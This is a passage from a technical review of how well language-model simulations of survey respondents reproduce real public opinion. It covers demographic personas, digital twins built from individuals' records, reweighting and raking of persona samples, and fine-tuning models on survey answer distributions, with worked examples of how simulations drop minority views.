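| Group | Real answers, from 1 to 5 | Simulated answers | Real share at the ends | Simulated share at the ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided group | 15%, 20%, 30%, 20%, 15% | 10%, 19%, 42%, 19%, 10% | 30% | 21% |
| Strong partisans | 0%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 60% | 0%, 1%, 2%, 14%, 83% | 60% | 83% |

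In the divided group, the most common answer is in the middle, so the model leaves out strong opinions at both ends. Among the partisans, the most common answer is at one end, so the model leaves out moderates and dissenters. "No trust at all" would likewise be too rare where most people have some trust, and too common where it is the usual answer.

If the sample contains both groups, the errors can partly cancel out. With two groups of equal size, 45% of people give an end answer, and the simulation shows 52%. That 7-point error combines opposite errors of 9 points in one group and 23 in the other.

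Questions with only two possible answers have no middle option, so the same tendency produces near-unanimity. In *Random Silicon Sampling*, 99.22% of simulated Republicans voted for Donald Trump, and nearly all simulated Democrats voted for Joe Biden. A model can also get a group's typical view wrong. *When Synthetic Users Fail*, for example, found that simulated confidence in banks depended far too much on political views.

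Bisbee and colleagues cite earlier research in which people also exaggerated partisan polarisation when they estimated other people's attitudes. When Bisbee's team changed the persona from "You are" to "I am", the simulated answers were less polarised, but their average error increased. The wording may affect whether the model imitates a person or describes a type of person.

### Errors in the human answers

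People also misreport their opinions on sensitive questions, so some of the difference between a simulation and a survey may come from error in the survey. Bisbee and colleagues acknowledge that the human survey could be further from the truth than the model, but argue that it would be irresponsible to assume this without a full count of public opinion to check against.

The risk depends partly on how the questions are asked. Interviewers spoke to the Chilean respondents face to face, according to the survey's manual, *Estudio Nacional de Opinión Pública Nº 61* (2024). Some people who distrust the police may have been reluctant to say so to a stranger, in which case the true level of trust is below 57%. This is less of a concern for the question about political parties, since nearly everyone was willing to express distrust of them.

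Misreporting by survey respondents is unlikely to explain harmlessness bias, because it usually moves answers towards the acceptable option too. If some respondents hid their opposition to same-sex marriage, real support was lower than the survey showed and the simulation was even further from the truth. For the simulation to be right about Black Americans' views of diversity, about 43% of them would have had to hold the more acceptable view and tell the survey otherwise.

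Misreporting is a more plausible explanation in the stereotype study. People may rate marginalised groups more favourably, and privileged groups less favourably, than they privately view them. The models' harsher ratings could be closer to those private views, or they could repeat stereotypes from the training text. Agreement between human raters doesn't show which is true, because the raters may all adjust their answers in the same way.

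*Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* notes that question format and interview method can shift the share of people choosing an option by several percentage points. Small differences between a simulation and a single survey may therefore mean little. But such effects can't plausibly explain a simulated sample in which nobody has visited an emergency room.

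Inaccurate human answers also don't explain why the language models in the European study failed to predict individuals. Such answers make prediction harder for any method, yet the conventional statistical model did much better on the same data. For the country averages, Wang found a median correlation of 0.98 between two random halves of the human sample, so chance had little effect on the ranking. Misreporting could still affect both halves equally, and people in some countries may be more reluctant to admit distrust than people in others.

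Some of the evidence doesn't depend on whether human answers are accurate. Answer options that disappeared when simulated people chose from a list reappeared when the same model stated probabilities for the same personas, so the change must come from how the researcher asked the model.

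## Simulations built from a real person's earlier answers

Demographic personas may fail because they contain too little information. Age, race and party can't reveal that someone voted against their own party, but that person's earlier survey answers might. Researchers have tested this with digital twins, which are simulations prompted with a long record of one real person's answers. The extra information helps a model tell people apart, but it has done much less to improve estimates for the whole population, and it restores only part of the variety missing from simulated answers.

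### How researchers build a digital twin

To build a twin, a researcher collects information about one person, such as an interview transcript or answers to hundreds of survey questions, and adds it to the model's prompt. Researchers usually don't train the model further, though some also fine-tune it on survey answers. The model then answers a new question as that person. The researcher asks the person the same question and compares the two answers.

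*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) built its simulations from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of more than 2,000 Americans. Each person had answered 500 questions over four sessions, which took an average of 145 minutes in total. Of these questions, 279 came from personality tests and 85 measured cognitive ability. The rest covered demographics, economic preferences, shopping decisions and classic experiments on biased judgement. Each person's full record ran to about 128,000 characters, but a summary a tenth as long worked about as well.

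Few companies have records like these. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) addresses a more common situation in marketing, where a firm must build twins from data it already holds, such as loyalty-programme records and repeat surveys. The firm collected that data for other purposes, so it may contain little about the subject of a new question.

### Accuracy relative to the person's own consistency

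People don't always give the same answer twice. Researchers therefore often ask participants the same questions again, typically two weeks later, and divide the twin's accuracy by the participants' own:

relative accuracy = twin's accuracy / retest accuracy

If a twin matches 68 of a person's 100 answers, and the person repeats 80 of the 100 two weeks later, the twin's relative accuracy is 68/80, or 85%, even though it got 32 answers wrong. If the person had repeated only 70 answers, the same twin would score 97%.

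Dividing a model's accuracy by the person's retest accuracy allows for answers given on a whim, which no model can predict, but retest accuracy is not a true upper limit. Suppose someone answers "yes" 80% of the time. Two of this person's answers will match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a model that always says "yes" will be right 80% of the time, giving it a relative accuracy of 118%. The measure therefore rewards a model for always giving the most likely answer, as raw match rates do.

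The accuracy measure used by Peng and colleagues also gives credit for guessing. It is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, expressed as a fraction of the scale's length. The last column of the table shows their results divided by the retest accuracy of people in the same dataset. These figures are approximate because the retest used different questions.

| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Relative accuracy |
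|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 62.9% | 77% |
| Digital twins | 74.8% | 92% |
| The same people, asked again | 81.7% | 100% |

Random answers reach 77%. The twins covered 63% of the distance between that score and people's own consistency, which is less impressive than 92%.

Measuring accuracy by distance also favours answers in the middle of the scale. If people's answers are spread evenly over a five-point scale, a model that answers 3 for everyone is 70% accurate, while one that reproduces the real spread but assigns the answers to people at random is 60% accurate.

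### Agents built from interviews

The strongest favourable result comes from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), in which Park and colleagues built twins, called generative agents, from interviews with more than 1,000 people. The agents answered questions from the General Social Survey with a relative accuracy of 85%. Their accuracy also varied less between racial and ideological groups than it did for agents given only demographic descriptions.

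The smaller gaps are the best evidence that knowing more about individuals can help models simulate minority groups more accurately. In an interview, people can explain views that their demographic traits would not suggest, and this information should matter most for people whom stereotypes fit worst.

A simulation can be equally accurate for different groups and still leave out minority opinion within them. Suppose 80% of Black respondents answer yes to a question and 80% of White respondents answer no. A model that gives everyone their group's majority answer is right 80% of the time in both groups, so there is no gap in accuracy, even though the model has removed the 20% in each group who disagree.

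### Nineteen new studies of the same people

Peng and colleagues tested whether twins would do as well on questions that a model could not have seen in training. They ran 19 studies on people from the Twin-2K-500 dataset and on their twins. The subjects included politics, privacy, fairness, luxury goods, news and jobs, and some of the studies were entirely new. They preregistered 164 outcomes, such as how willing a person was to share an article. The main model was GPT-4.1.

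Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between the twins' answers and those of the people they represented was 0.197. The correlation was above zero for 157 of the outcomes, so the twins did contain some information about individuals, but an average of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people.

Twins with the full record were not significantly more accurate than personas with only 14 demographic traits (p = 0.37), but they did have a higher correlation. For example, when the outcome was a feeling of lacking control, the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 89.2% to 90.7%. The twins were much better at identifying who felt less in control than others, but the demographic personas were already close to most people's answers on the scale.

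The richer record didn't make the twins' average answer more accurate either. On a typical outcome, the twins' average differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations. The researchers estimate that the average answer of ten randomly chosen people would be about as accurate.

The twins compare better with the alternatives at telling individuals apart. XGBoost, a conventional machine-learning method, needed answers from about 180 people to each new question to match the twins' correlation. A researcher without any such answers can't use this kind of method at all. But a researcher who has asked 180 people can already estimate the average with a standard error of about 0.07 standard deviations, far smaller than the twins' typical error.

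The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. More personal information increased the variation, but not to the human level. Part of the gap may come from the sampling method, because the researchers got their best results at a temperature of 0.

### Stereotyping, and whose twins are less accurate

Another version of the paper, *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, groups the twins' failures into five distortions: stereotyping, too little individuality, uneven accuracy between groups, ideological bias and excessive rationality. Stereotyping matters most for minority opinion. A twin stereotypes when it relies on a person's demographic group and neglects evidence in that person's own record.

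A person's earlier answers can shift the model's probabilities without changing the answer it gives. Imagine a woman whose earlier answers suggest an 80% chance that she supports a policy, while only 15% of people with her demographic traits support it. If the model gives her demographics three times as much weight as her answers, it will estimate about a 31% chance of support. At a temperature of 0, it picks the most likely answer, so her simulated twin will answer "oppose", as will the twin of anyone else in her position. Sampling answers from the probabilities would keep some of these dissenters.

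A demographic label can outweigh a person's own earlier answers, as it did in Wang, Shan and Ku's experiment with swapped profiles. That experiment used only eight earlier answers per person, so the effect may be weaker in a simulation built from 500 answers. A researcher could test this by repeating the swap with full records.

*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) found that rare answers and questions with widely varying answers were the hardest to simulate, as one would expect if models give too much weight to the typical answer. Twins are therefore least reliable where individual data would be most valuable, because researchers hardly need them to predict an opinion that nearly everyone holds.

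Peng and colleagues found that twins built from 500 earlier answers were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Ratto found a similar disadvantage for people with less education and lower incomes when models had only demographic personas, so adding the earlier answers did not remove it.

The way accuracy is measured may explain why the twins were more accurate for moderates, even though strong partisans are usually easy to predict. If a twin answers 3 on a five-point scale, it scores 100% for a person who also answers 3 but only 50% for someone who answers 1 or 5. Twins whose answers vary too little will therefore tend to be less accurate for people with extreme views, even if their answers fall on the correct side of the scale.

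Inconsistent answers could explain some of the gap in accuracy by education. Suppose twins are 72% accurate for a group whose members repeat 80% of their answers on a retest, and 63% accurate for a group whose members repeat 70%. Dividing each group's accuracy by its own retest accuracy gives 90% for both. For comparing groups, this is more useful than dividing by the same figure for everyone, because it would show whether twins simulate a group poorly or the group's answers are harder to predict. But it can hide a problem if people in one group answer inconsistently because they find the survey's wording unclear.

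### Pew Research Center's test

Pew Research Center published a study of digital twins on September 30, 2026. The study used prompts containing profile information about each person and compared the simulated answers with the results of high-quality polls. It also examined questions about current events, factual knowledge and differences between AI models.

Smith reported that the simulations in this study exaggerated group differences and produced near-universal answers, as demographic personas often do. Basing each simulated respondent on a real person evidently didn't prevent these errors.

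The twins' especially large errors for Black adults could come from stereotyping as well as from scarce text. Scarce text is a less likely cause of the similar errors for Republicans. Comparing twins with and without their demographic labels would help separate the effects of stereotyping from those of scarce text.

Pew is not a neutral party, because it surveys people and considers speaking to them essential to measuring public opinion. Bessette Pitney Text's *Why Polling Is Difficult This year* (2026) quotes an article by Pew's president, Michael Dimock, who wrote that polls with no human respondents were becoming more common and that Pew's research had found them an unreliable substitute for public opinion. He distinguished them from invented polls, which were also circulating before the 2026 midterm elections.

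### Verasight's modelled respondents

In June 2026 Verasight published a test of simulated respondents built from the Census records of 1,000 adults, which contain no political opinions. Verasight also calls these digital twins, but they were not copies of particular people. It used about 15,000 of its own survey interviews to predict each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of the economy and news habits. GPT-5.4 then estimated how likely each simulated person was to choose each answer to 16 questions.

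The average error for the whole sample was 6.6 percentage points. For party groups it was much larger:

| Group | Average error |
|---|---|
| Whole sample | 6.6 points |
| Independents | 10.4 points |
| Republicans | 11.7 points |
| Democrats | 13.8 points |

Pew's twins exaggerated group differences, but Verasight's understated the gap between the parties, with simulated Republicans and Democrats both coming out too close to an even split. Verasight found no such problem for Black voters, young people or college graduates, although these groups also lean strongly Democratic.

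The way Verasight assigned political traits may explain this. It predicted party, ideology and past vote with separate statistical models, each using demographic and geographic information. Suppose that among people with the same demographics and location, half are Republicans, half are Democrats, and everyone votes for their own party. If the researcher draws party and vote separately, half of the simulated Republicans will have voted Democratic. The totals will be correct, but each party will contain people with contradictory opinions, and a language model that answers according to their profiles will put both parties near the middle.

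This would also explain why the problem affected party groups and not racial ones. Race came from the Census record, so the statistical models could use it to predict political traits. The traits were therefore about right for Black adults as a group, even if they didn't fit together for each person. Independents had the smallest error of the three party groups, perhaps because they were already closer to an even split.

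Verasight estimates that the predicted traits account for 3.6 points of the 6.6-point error and the language model for the other 3.0. This division is rough because the 3.6 points measure how far the national totals for the traits were from the real ones, and those totals can be correct even when the combinations of traits are wrong.

Asking the model to reason about the person before answering cut the error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 cut the error by only 0.1 points. Adding current news made most estimates worse, because the simulated people moved towards the national opinion described in the news summary and became more alike.

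In *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, Verasight tested a similar method on 14 races. It used a GPT-6 model and fixed its forecasts five weeks before the vote, so the model couldn't have learned the results. The forecasts picked the winner in 9 races, and polling averages from the same day did so in 10. The typical error in the margin between the parties was 8.3 points for the simulation and 6.4 for the polls.

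The simulation leaned too far towards the Republicans by 5.7 points, and the polls by 3.8. Without these leans, their typical errors would have been about 6.0 and 5.1 points. With only 14 races, the difference between those errors could easily be due to chance.

The newer model still understated differences between groups, though it usually got their direction right. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.79 with group results from the CNN Voter Poll. It was least accurate for young voters, independents who leaned towards neither party and people who had not voted in 2024. These people have weaker ties to a party, so a profile based on party and past vote gives less information about them.

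### Why the studies reach different conclusions

Some of the disagreement comes from using different measures. Park and colleagues, who reported the higher correlation, calculated it across questions for each person, while Peng and colleagues calculated it across people for each question. A correlation across questions can be high even if the model has no information about individuals.

Suppose three questions have average answers of 2, 5 and 8 on a ten-point scale, and one person answers 3, 4 and 9. A model that gives everyone the average answers has a correlation of 0.93 with this person across the questions, because it has learned which questions get low answers and which get high ones. But it can't distinguish one person from another. Only a correlation across people, calculated separately for each question, tests whether a simulation can identify the people who disagree with their group.

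Familiar questions also make a simulation look better. Researchers have used the General Social Survey for decades, and a model's training text may describe how Americans answer it and how those answers relate to one another. The earlier test of Twin-2K-500 also relied on known experiments and surveys. Its twins had a relative accuracy of 88% but reproduced only about half of the experimental effects tested. A twin can therefore come close to a person's individual answers and still fail to show how people respond to a change in wording or circumstances.

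The contents of the record also matter. Peng and colleagues' twins did better on personality and social questions than on political ones. Their records contained hundreds of personality questions but little political information beyond party and ideology. An interview may cover more subjects, but it will contain nothing useful about an issue that neither the interviewer nor the participant raised.

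Verasight's results show the same dependence. Its simulated people had a party, an ideology and a past vote, which together explain over 95% of the variation in approval of Donald Trump and in voting intentions for Congress. The errors on those two questions were 2.1 and 1.8 points, close to what a second poll of 1,000 people would produce by chance. The error was 8.8 points on statehood for Washington, DC, 9.2 on deportation and 12.8 on how much people had heard about the US military strike in Venezuela. A pollster simulating an unfamiliar or sensitive question could test twins on similar questions first, but a good result on presidential approval would be weak evidence that the twins would be accurate on the new question.

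## Reweighting the simulated sample to match the population

Importance reweighting changes how much each simulated answer counts, so that the sample's composition matches the population's. It doesn't change the answers themselves, which digital twins are meant to improve. Pollsters reweight human surveys in the same way when some kinds of people respond more often than others.

### How the weights work

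A simulated respondent with traits x gets the weight

w(x) = p(x) / q(x),

where p(x) is the share of the population with those traits and q(x) is their share of the simulated sample. People who are too rare in the sample get a weight above 1, and people who are too common get one below 1.

Suppose a researcher simulates 1,000 people to estimate distrust of the courts. Group B makes up 20% of the population but only 5% of the sample.

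| Group | Population share | Simulated share | Weight | True distrust | Simulated distrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 95% | 0.84 | 40% | 42% |
| B | 20% | 5% | 4 | 70% | 50% |

The true level of distrust is 46%, but the simulation gives 42.4% without weights and 43.6% with them. The weighted sample has the right composition, so the remaining 2.4-point error comes from wrong answers within the groups, which no weighting by traits can correct.

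The estimate for group B is 50% with or without weights, because all of its members have the same weight. Kim (2026), in *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, confirmed the equivalent result with human data, where weighting a survey to the right totals for sex and age left the estimate for each combination of sex and age unchanged. Giving a minority group more weight can therefore improve the national estimate, but not the estimate for the group itself. Weights can change a group's estimate only if they correct the mix of people within it, for example if the simulated Black respondents are too young.

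Unequal weights also make an estimate less precise. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted respondents that would give about the same precision:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

In the example, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 1,474, so the effective sample size is about 679. The 50 members of group B now account for a fifth of the estimate, so chance variation in their answers affects it more. Simulating more members of group B would easily restore the precision, but the estimate would still converge on 43.6%.

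### When reweighting works

Reweighting can correct a sample's composition if the answers within groups are right and every relevant kind of person is present. If the model in the example had given the correct 40% and 70%, the unweighted estimate would have been 41.5%, and the weights would have raised it to exactly 46%.

Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, separate the error from having the wrong people from the error in what those people answer. If t(x) is the true level of distrust in a group and s(x) is the simulated one, then

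total error = Σ (q(x) − p(x)) × t(x) + Σ q(x) × (s(x) − t(x)).

The first sum is the composition error and the second is the answer error. In the two-group example they are:

| Estimate | Composition error | Answer error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted, 42.4% | −4.5 points | +0.9 points | −3.6 points |
| Weighted, 43.6% | 0 | −2.4 points | −2.4 points |

The weights remove the entire 4.5-point composition error but improve the estimate by only 1.2 points. They also give more influence to group B, where the model's answers are 20 points too low.

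The size of the correction depends on how much the simulated groups differ. Group B's share of the sample is 15 points too small, and the simulated groups differ by 8 points, so the weights move the estimate by 0.15 × 8 = 1.2 points. The real groups differ by 30 points, so the full correction would be 0.15 × 30 = 4.5 points. Reweighting therefore corrects too little when the model understates the difference between groups, not at all when it gives both groups the same answer, and too much when it exaggerates the difference.

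Reweighting can even make an accurate estimate less accurate. If the model had put distrust at 45% in group A and 65% in group B, the composition and answer errors would have cancelled out, giving an unweighted estimate of 46%. Reweighting would have raised it to 49%.

The method also needs at least a few simulated people of every relevant kind. If q(x) is zero, the formula divides by zero because there is nobody to give the weight to. Similarly, if no simulated respondent answers "no trust at all", the weighted share of that answer is still 0%.

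Many of the comparisons with national surveys built their personas from the survey's own respondents, so the simulated sample already had the same composition as the real one. Reweighting could not have reduced the large error that Shor and colleagues found for Black Republicans, for example. Reweighting is more relevant when the personas come from another source, such as a company's customer records or a ready-made persona dataset.

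### Raking and combinations of traits

To calculate exact weights, researchers need the population share of every combination of traits, such as women in their thirties in Seoul, but they often know only the totals for each trait. In raking, they adjust the weights to match the population totals for sex, then age, then region. Each adjustment slightly disturbs the totals matched before it, so they repeat the cycle until all the totals match.

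A simulated sample can match the population's totals for each trait but still have the wrong combinations of traits. Suppose that 10% of a population is Black and 50% is Republican, but only 10% of Black people are Republicans, so Black Republicans make up 1% of the population. If a program assigns race and party independently, Black Republicans will make up 5% of the simulated sample. The totals for race and party are already right, so raking gives everyone a weight of 1 and leaves five times as many Black Republicans as there should be.

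Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, found errors of this kind in Nemotron-Personas-Korea, a set of one million fictional adults that the chipmaker NVIDIA released in April 2026. The totals for age, sex and province closely matched official statistics. But according to NVIDIA's documentation, sex, income, education and field of study influence a persona's occupation independently, without interactions, and the combinations were often unrealistic:

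- Women's share of jobs in male-dominated occupations was two to three times as large as in the official figures. Whether this gap failed Bae's formal test depended on how the job titles were sorted into categories.
- Among real graduates, the shares of engineering and humanities graduates who work as plant and machine operators differ by 14.8 points. Among the personas they differed by 1 point.
- The share of personas in military service stayed between 1.1% and 1.7%, against a baseline of 26% to 29% for conscripts.

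Some totals were wrong too. The dataset had 9.3 points too few unmarried people and 7.1 points too many with a bachelor's degree.

Raking to the totals for age, sex and province would barely affect the occupational errors. South Korea publishes a table of occupation by sex, so a researcher could weight by both together, but few combinations of traits have such a table. Bae compared the personas only with official statistics and did not test how the errors affect simulated opinions.

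### Adjusting a million Korean personas

Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, examined the same personas by sex, age group and province, a combination for which NVIDIA reports no such independence assumption. They divided the population into 204 cells and compared the dataset with South Korea's April 2026 resident register. They then tried raking and cell weighting, which weights each cell by p(x)/q(x).

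| Adjustment | Largest possible error in a subgroup's share | Range of weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.81 points | All 1 |
| Raking | 0.73 points | 0.91 to 1.09 |
| Cell weighting | 0 | 0.87 to 1.24 |

A subgroup here is any combination of the cells, and cell weighting leaves no error by construction. Weighting lost very little precision, since the effective sample size was about 998,000 even with cell weighting.

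The first figure in the table also limits how much reweighting can achieve. If 1.81% of the sample is misplaced, correcting that can change a simulated percentage by at most 1.81 points, and by that much only if everyone who gains weight gave one answer and everyone who loses weight gave the other. Many of the errors researchers have found in simulated opinions are far larger.

The result also depended on which official statistics Song and Hong used. The largest possible error was only 0.75 points against the January 2025 register and 0.56 against the 2024 census of Korean nationals. People aged 70 and over made up 15.2% of the personas but 16.3% of the April 2026 register, mainly because the population had aged since early 2025. Researchers who weight a persona dataset should therefore use current figures for the population they want to describe.

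Rare combinations can still make cell weighting impossible. When Song and Hong used single years of age, 25 of the 2,754 cells contained no personas. Smaller samples can leave cells empty even with the original 204 cells. The smallest of these holds 246 of the million personas, and a random sample of 1,000 would miss it about 78% of the time.

An entire age group can also be missing. The dataset starts at age 19, while the Korean media survey that Kim used starts its teenage group at 10. Kim's simulated "teenagers" were therefore all 19, and their answers matched those of real 19-year-olds far better than those of the teenage group as a whole. Giving the 19-year-olds more weight would not have made up for the missing 10- to 18-year-olds.

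Song and Hong tested the dataset's composition but not its answers, and they describe demographic alignment as necessary but not sufficient for valid responses. They cite a 2014 simulation study of Korean election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced the systematic bias. Weighting helped more when the traits explained the answer better.

### Tests on simulated answers

*Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* tested how raking affects the accuracy of simulated answers. Its samples of 500 personas differed from the population targets by up to 5.4 points on a single trait, so raking had some imbalance to correct. But raking barely changed the average error, which went from 17.56 to 17.71 points when simulated people chose their answers from a list and from 10.64 to 10.60 points when they stated probabilities.

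The paper also redrew one American sample so that its mix of people better matched the larger file it came from. The answer options that nobody had chosen still went unchosen, though the sample's composition changed only slightly.

Kim describes a similar finding by Gordon and colleagues (2026), who applied the same statistical model and population weighting to simulated respondents and a human sample. The weighting did not change the remaining error in the simulated answers. Kim's own comparison also combines the simulation with human answers, which can correct errors that weighting by traits can't.

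The raking test reports average errors for whole populations, so it doesn't show whether any minority group's estimates improved.

### Personas written by a model

Some researchers have a language model write the personas as well as answer the questions. The model expands a short demographic profile into a paragraph about someone's job, hobbies and values. Researchers add this detail to make the simulated people more varied, but it can shift their opinions.

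*LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) simulated the 2024 US presidential election using personas with different amounts of model-written detail. The more the model wrote, the further the results moved from the real ones and towards the Democrats. With the most detail, every state in the simulation voted Democratic. Personas with only census information came closest to the real result.

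The simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections drifted in the same direction, even though the models' training text presumably included those results. The researchers also gave each set of personas to the other models, and the bias appeared in all of them, so the drift probably did not come only from one model's way of answering.

The model-written descriptions were also too positive and tended to omit hardship. A sample built from them could leave out the people whose experiences matter most for questions about debt, discrimination or trust in the police.

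Demographic weights can't correct this skew because it occurs within each demographic group. The sample may contain the right number of older men in rural Texas, but the descriptions may give too many of them liberal values. A researcher could label each persona's ideology and weight the sample to match survey figures, if at least some of the simulated men were conservative. But most of the other details, such as how optimistic people are or how often they volunteer, have no comparable population figures.

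### Selecting personas by their answers

Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, tried to avoid both problems by basing personas on real people's writing and selecting them by their answers. A model produced about 160,000 personas by summarising the posts of individual bloggers and users of Reddit and Twitter. Each persona then answered a 50-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits. The researchers compared the results with those of about a million people who had taken the same test online.

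They weighted each persona by the same ratio, p(x)/q(x), except that x was now a set of answers instead of demographic traits. A persona got a high weight if answers like its own were more common among real people than among the other personas. The researchers kept the 70% of personas with the highest weights. They then used optimal transport, a method for matching two distributions with the smallest total distance between paired points, to favour personas whose answers were close to real people's, and drew a final set of 5,000.

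The table shows the average of four measures of distance from the human answers, so lower is better. The Big Five figures cover three models.

| Persona set | Big Five questionnaire | Three other questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Best existing set | 0.383 | 0.337 |
| Random selection from the new personas | 0.263 | 0.239 |
| Selection to match human answers | 0.186 | 0.226 |

On the Big Five, selection reduced the distance by 29% compared with choosing at random from the same personas. This test favors selection, because the researchers had selected the personas to match those same answers. On the other questionnaires, which measured traits such as perseverance and concern for the future, selection reduced the distance by only 5%. Most of the advantage over existing persona sets on these questionnaires came from using real people's posts rather than from selection.

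Hu and colleagues also compared their method with raking, using one model and the average Wasserstein distance across the Big Five traits. The distance was 0.222 for random selection, 0.206 for raking and 0.162 for the full method. Selecting by answers can do more than demographic weighting because it can favour the unusual members of a demographic group. But it needs human answers to a related questionnaire, and personality scores may be only weakly related to someone's trust in the courts.

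For particular groups, the researchers retrieved the most relevant personas and had a model rewrite them. Compared with the full set of personas, this reduced the average Wasserstein distance by 34% for American high-school students, and by 2% to 7% for people in East Asia, North America and Western Europe. These gains come from the retrieval and rewriting as well as the selection. None of these tests covered a minority group within a country.

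The rewriting may remove minority opinions that remained in the personas after the selection. One instruction specified an American with "mainstream perspectives" on national identity and social justice, and another specified a German with "typical views" on family life and social welfare.

The reference data come from people who chose to take an English-language personality test online, not from a random sample of the world's population, so matching them closely could move the simulated sample away from a national population. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their sources include few people with little online presence, and that filtering out harmful posts can underrepresent adversity and social tension. The selection step can't restore these people and experiences, because it chooses only from the personas that remain.

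## Training models on survey answers and widening the range of personas

Reweighting and selecting personas can't add opinions that no simulated respondent expresses, so researchers have tried to change the answers themselves. Some train the model further on real survey results. Others write personas that differ from one another in more ways, or remove memorised statistics that make the simulated answers too uniform.

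### Training on the full split of opinion

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a particular task. Here, each training example consists of a group, a question with its answer options, and the share of the group that chose each option in a real survey. The model receives the group and the question, and the probabilities it assigns to the options are its estimate of the shares. Training moves this estimate closer to the survey result.

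The usual measure of the remaining distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

loss = Σ p(a) × log(p(a) / q(a)), summed over the answers a,

where p is the survey's share and q is the model's. The loss is zero only when the two match. Like cross-entropy, it protects rare answers better than average error does. Cutting a 3% answer to 0.3% changes the estimate by less than 3 points, but it costs nearly as much as mistaking a 70/30 split for 55/45.

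A simpler method trains the model on each group's most common answer alone. For a group that splits 70/20/10, the target is 100/0/0, so the training teaches the model to drop minority answers. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) compared this method with training on the full shares, using Llama 2 7B. The average Wasserstein distance from the human answers was 0.173 before training, 0.163 after training on the most common answers, and 0.106 after training on the full shares. Giving every answer an equal share would have produced a distance of 0.178.

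They also tested Modular Pluralism, a system that combines models trained on text from different communities. It identified the most common answer 44% of the time, compared with 27% for an untrained model, but its distance was 0.285, far worse than that of an equal split.

### New questions and new countries

Suh and colleagues trained four open models on 3,229 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, using answers from 22 groups, each defined by a single trait, such as Black adults, Republicans or Muslims. They then tested the models on about 500 other Pew questions and 133 from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. Compared with the best alternative method, training reduced the distance between the models' answers and the human answers by 32% to 46% on the Pew questions and 39% to 42% on the General Social Survey questions.

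The best model, Llama 3 70B, reached 0.094 on the Pew questions. Resampling the survey's own respondents gave a near-perfect score of 0.031, so the model had covered a little over half of the distance from an equal split to that score. More data of the same kind would improve results slowly. A quarter of the training set produced about three-quarters of the improvement, and the researchers estimate that Mistral 7B would need 25 times as much data to get from 0.096 to 0.07.

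Training on survey answers also undid much of the damage from post-training. The post-trained version of Llama 2 7B improved from 0.308 to 0.109, almost level with the base model. On the General Social Survey, it was still worse than the base model, at 0.148 against 0.121.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, used the same approach to predict national results in the World Values Survey. They trained seven models on 150 questions and 46 countries, then tested them on other questions and countries. As a control, they repeated the tests with a randomly chosen country's name in place of the right one. The table shows the Wasserstein distances for the post-trained Llama 3 8B.

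| Test | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned, random country named | Fine-tuned, right country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| New African countries, familiar questions | 0.139 | 0.077 | 0.060 |
| Familiar countries, new questions | 0.130 | 0.077 | 0.073 |
| New African countries, new questions | 0.126 | 0.082 | 0.080 |

Most of the improvement came from learning how people in general answer surveys. When the prompt named a random country, 78% of the improvement remained on familiar questions, and 96% remained when both the questions and the countries were new.

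Success on a new country is less impressive if the model was trained on the same questions, because it has already seen how 46 other countries answered them. A pollster with a new question has no such answers to train the model on. Even after training, the models' predictions varied less from country to country than the real results did.

### Whether small groups gain as much

Suh and colleagues found that training Llama 2 7B closed between 38% and 54% of the gap between the untrained model and the resampling score for each of the 22 groups. They think the gains were similar because every group supplied the same number of training examples, regardless of its size. Muslims made up 0.7% of respondents in one of the Pew surveys, but their answers counted as much in training as those of White adults.

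Similar proportional gains can still leave groups unequally served. These are the results for Llama 3 70B on the General Social Survey:

| Group | Resampling score | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.014 | 0.153 | 0.083 |
| Black | 0.029 | 0.139 | 0.094 |
| Hispanic | 0.050 | 0.172 | 0.115 |
| Asian | 0.049 | 0.158 | 0.096 |
| Hindu | 0.095 | 0.223 | 0.166 |
| Muslim | 0.090 | 0.203 | 0.158 |

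Before training, the model's answers were closer to those of Black respondents than to those of White respondents, but after training they were closer to those of White respondents.

The distances for Hindus and Muslims remained the largest, though it is hard to tell how much of this is sampling noise. Suh and colleagues subtract the resampling score, which leaves 0.068 for Muslims and 0.069 for White respondents. If the squares of the errors add instead, as they do for independent errors, the remaining distances are about 0.13 for Muslims and 0.08 for White respondents. Neither calculation is exact for Wasserstein distances, so it is unclear whether the trained model matches Muslims' answers as closely as those of White respondents.

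The researchers also tested 23 groups that were absent from training, with new questions. Training closed an average of 43% of the gap for these groups, though many were similar to groups in the training data. For example, the model was trained on answers from conservatives but not from "very conservative" people. The gains were smallest for people whose race was listed as "other" (28%) and Orthodox Christians (30%). Suh and colleagues suspect that the "other" group is too diverse for a model to infer its opinions from those of the four racial groups in training.

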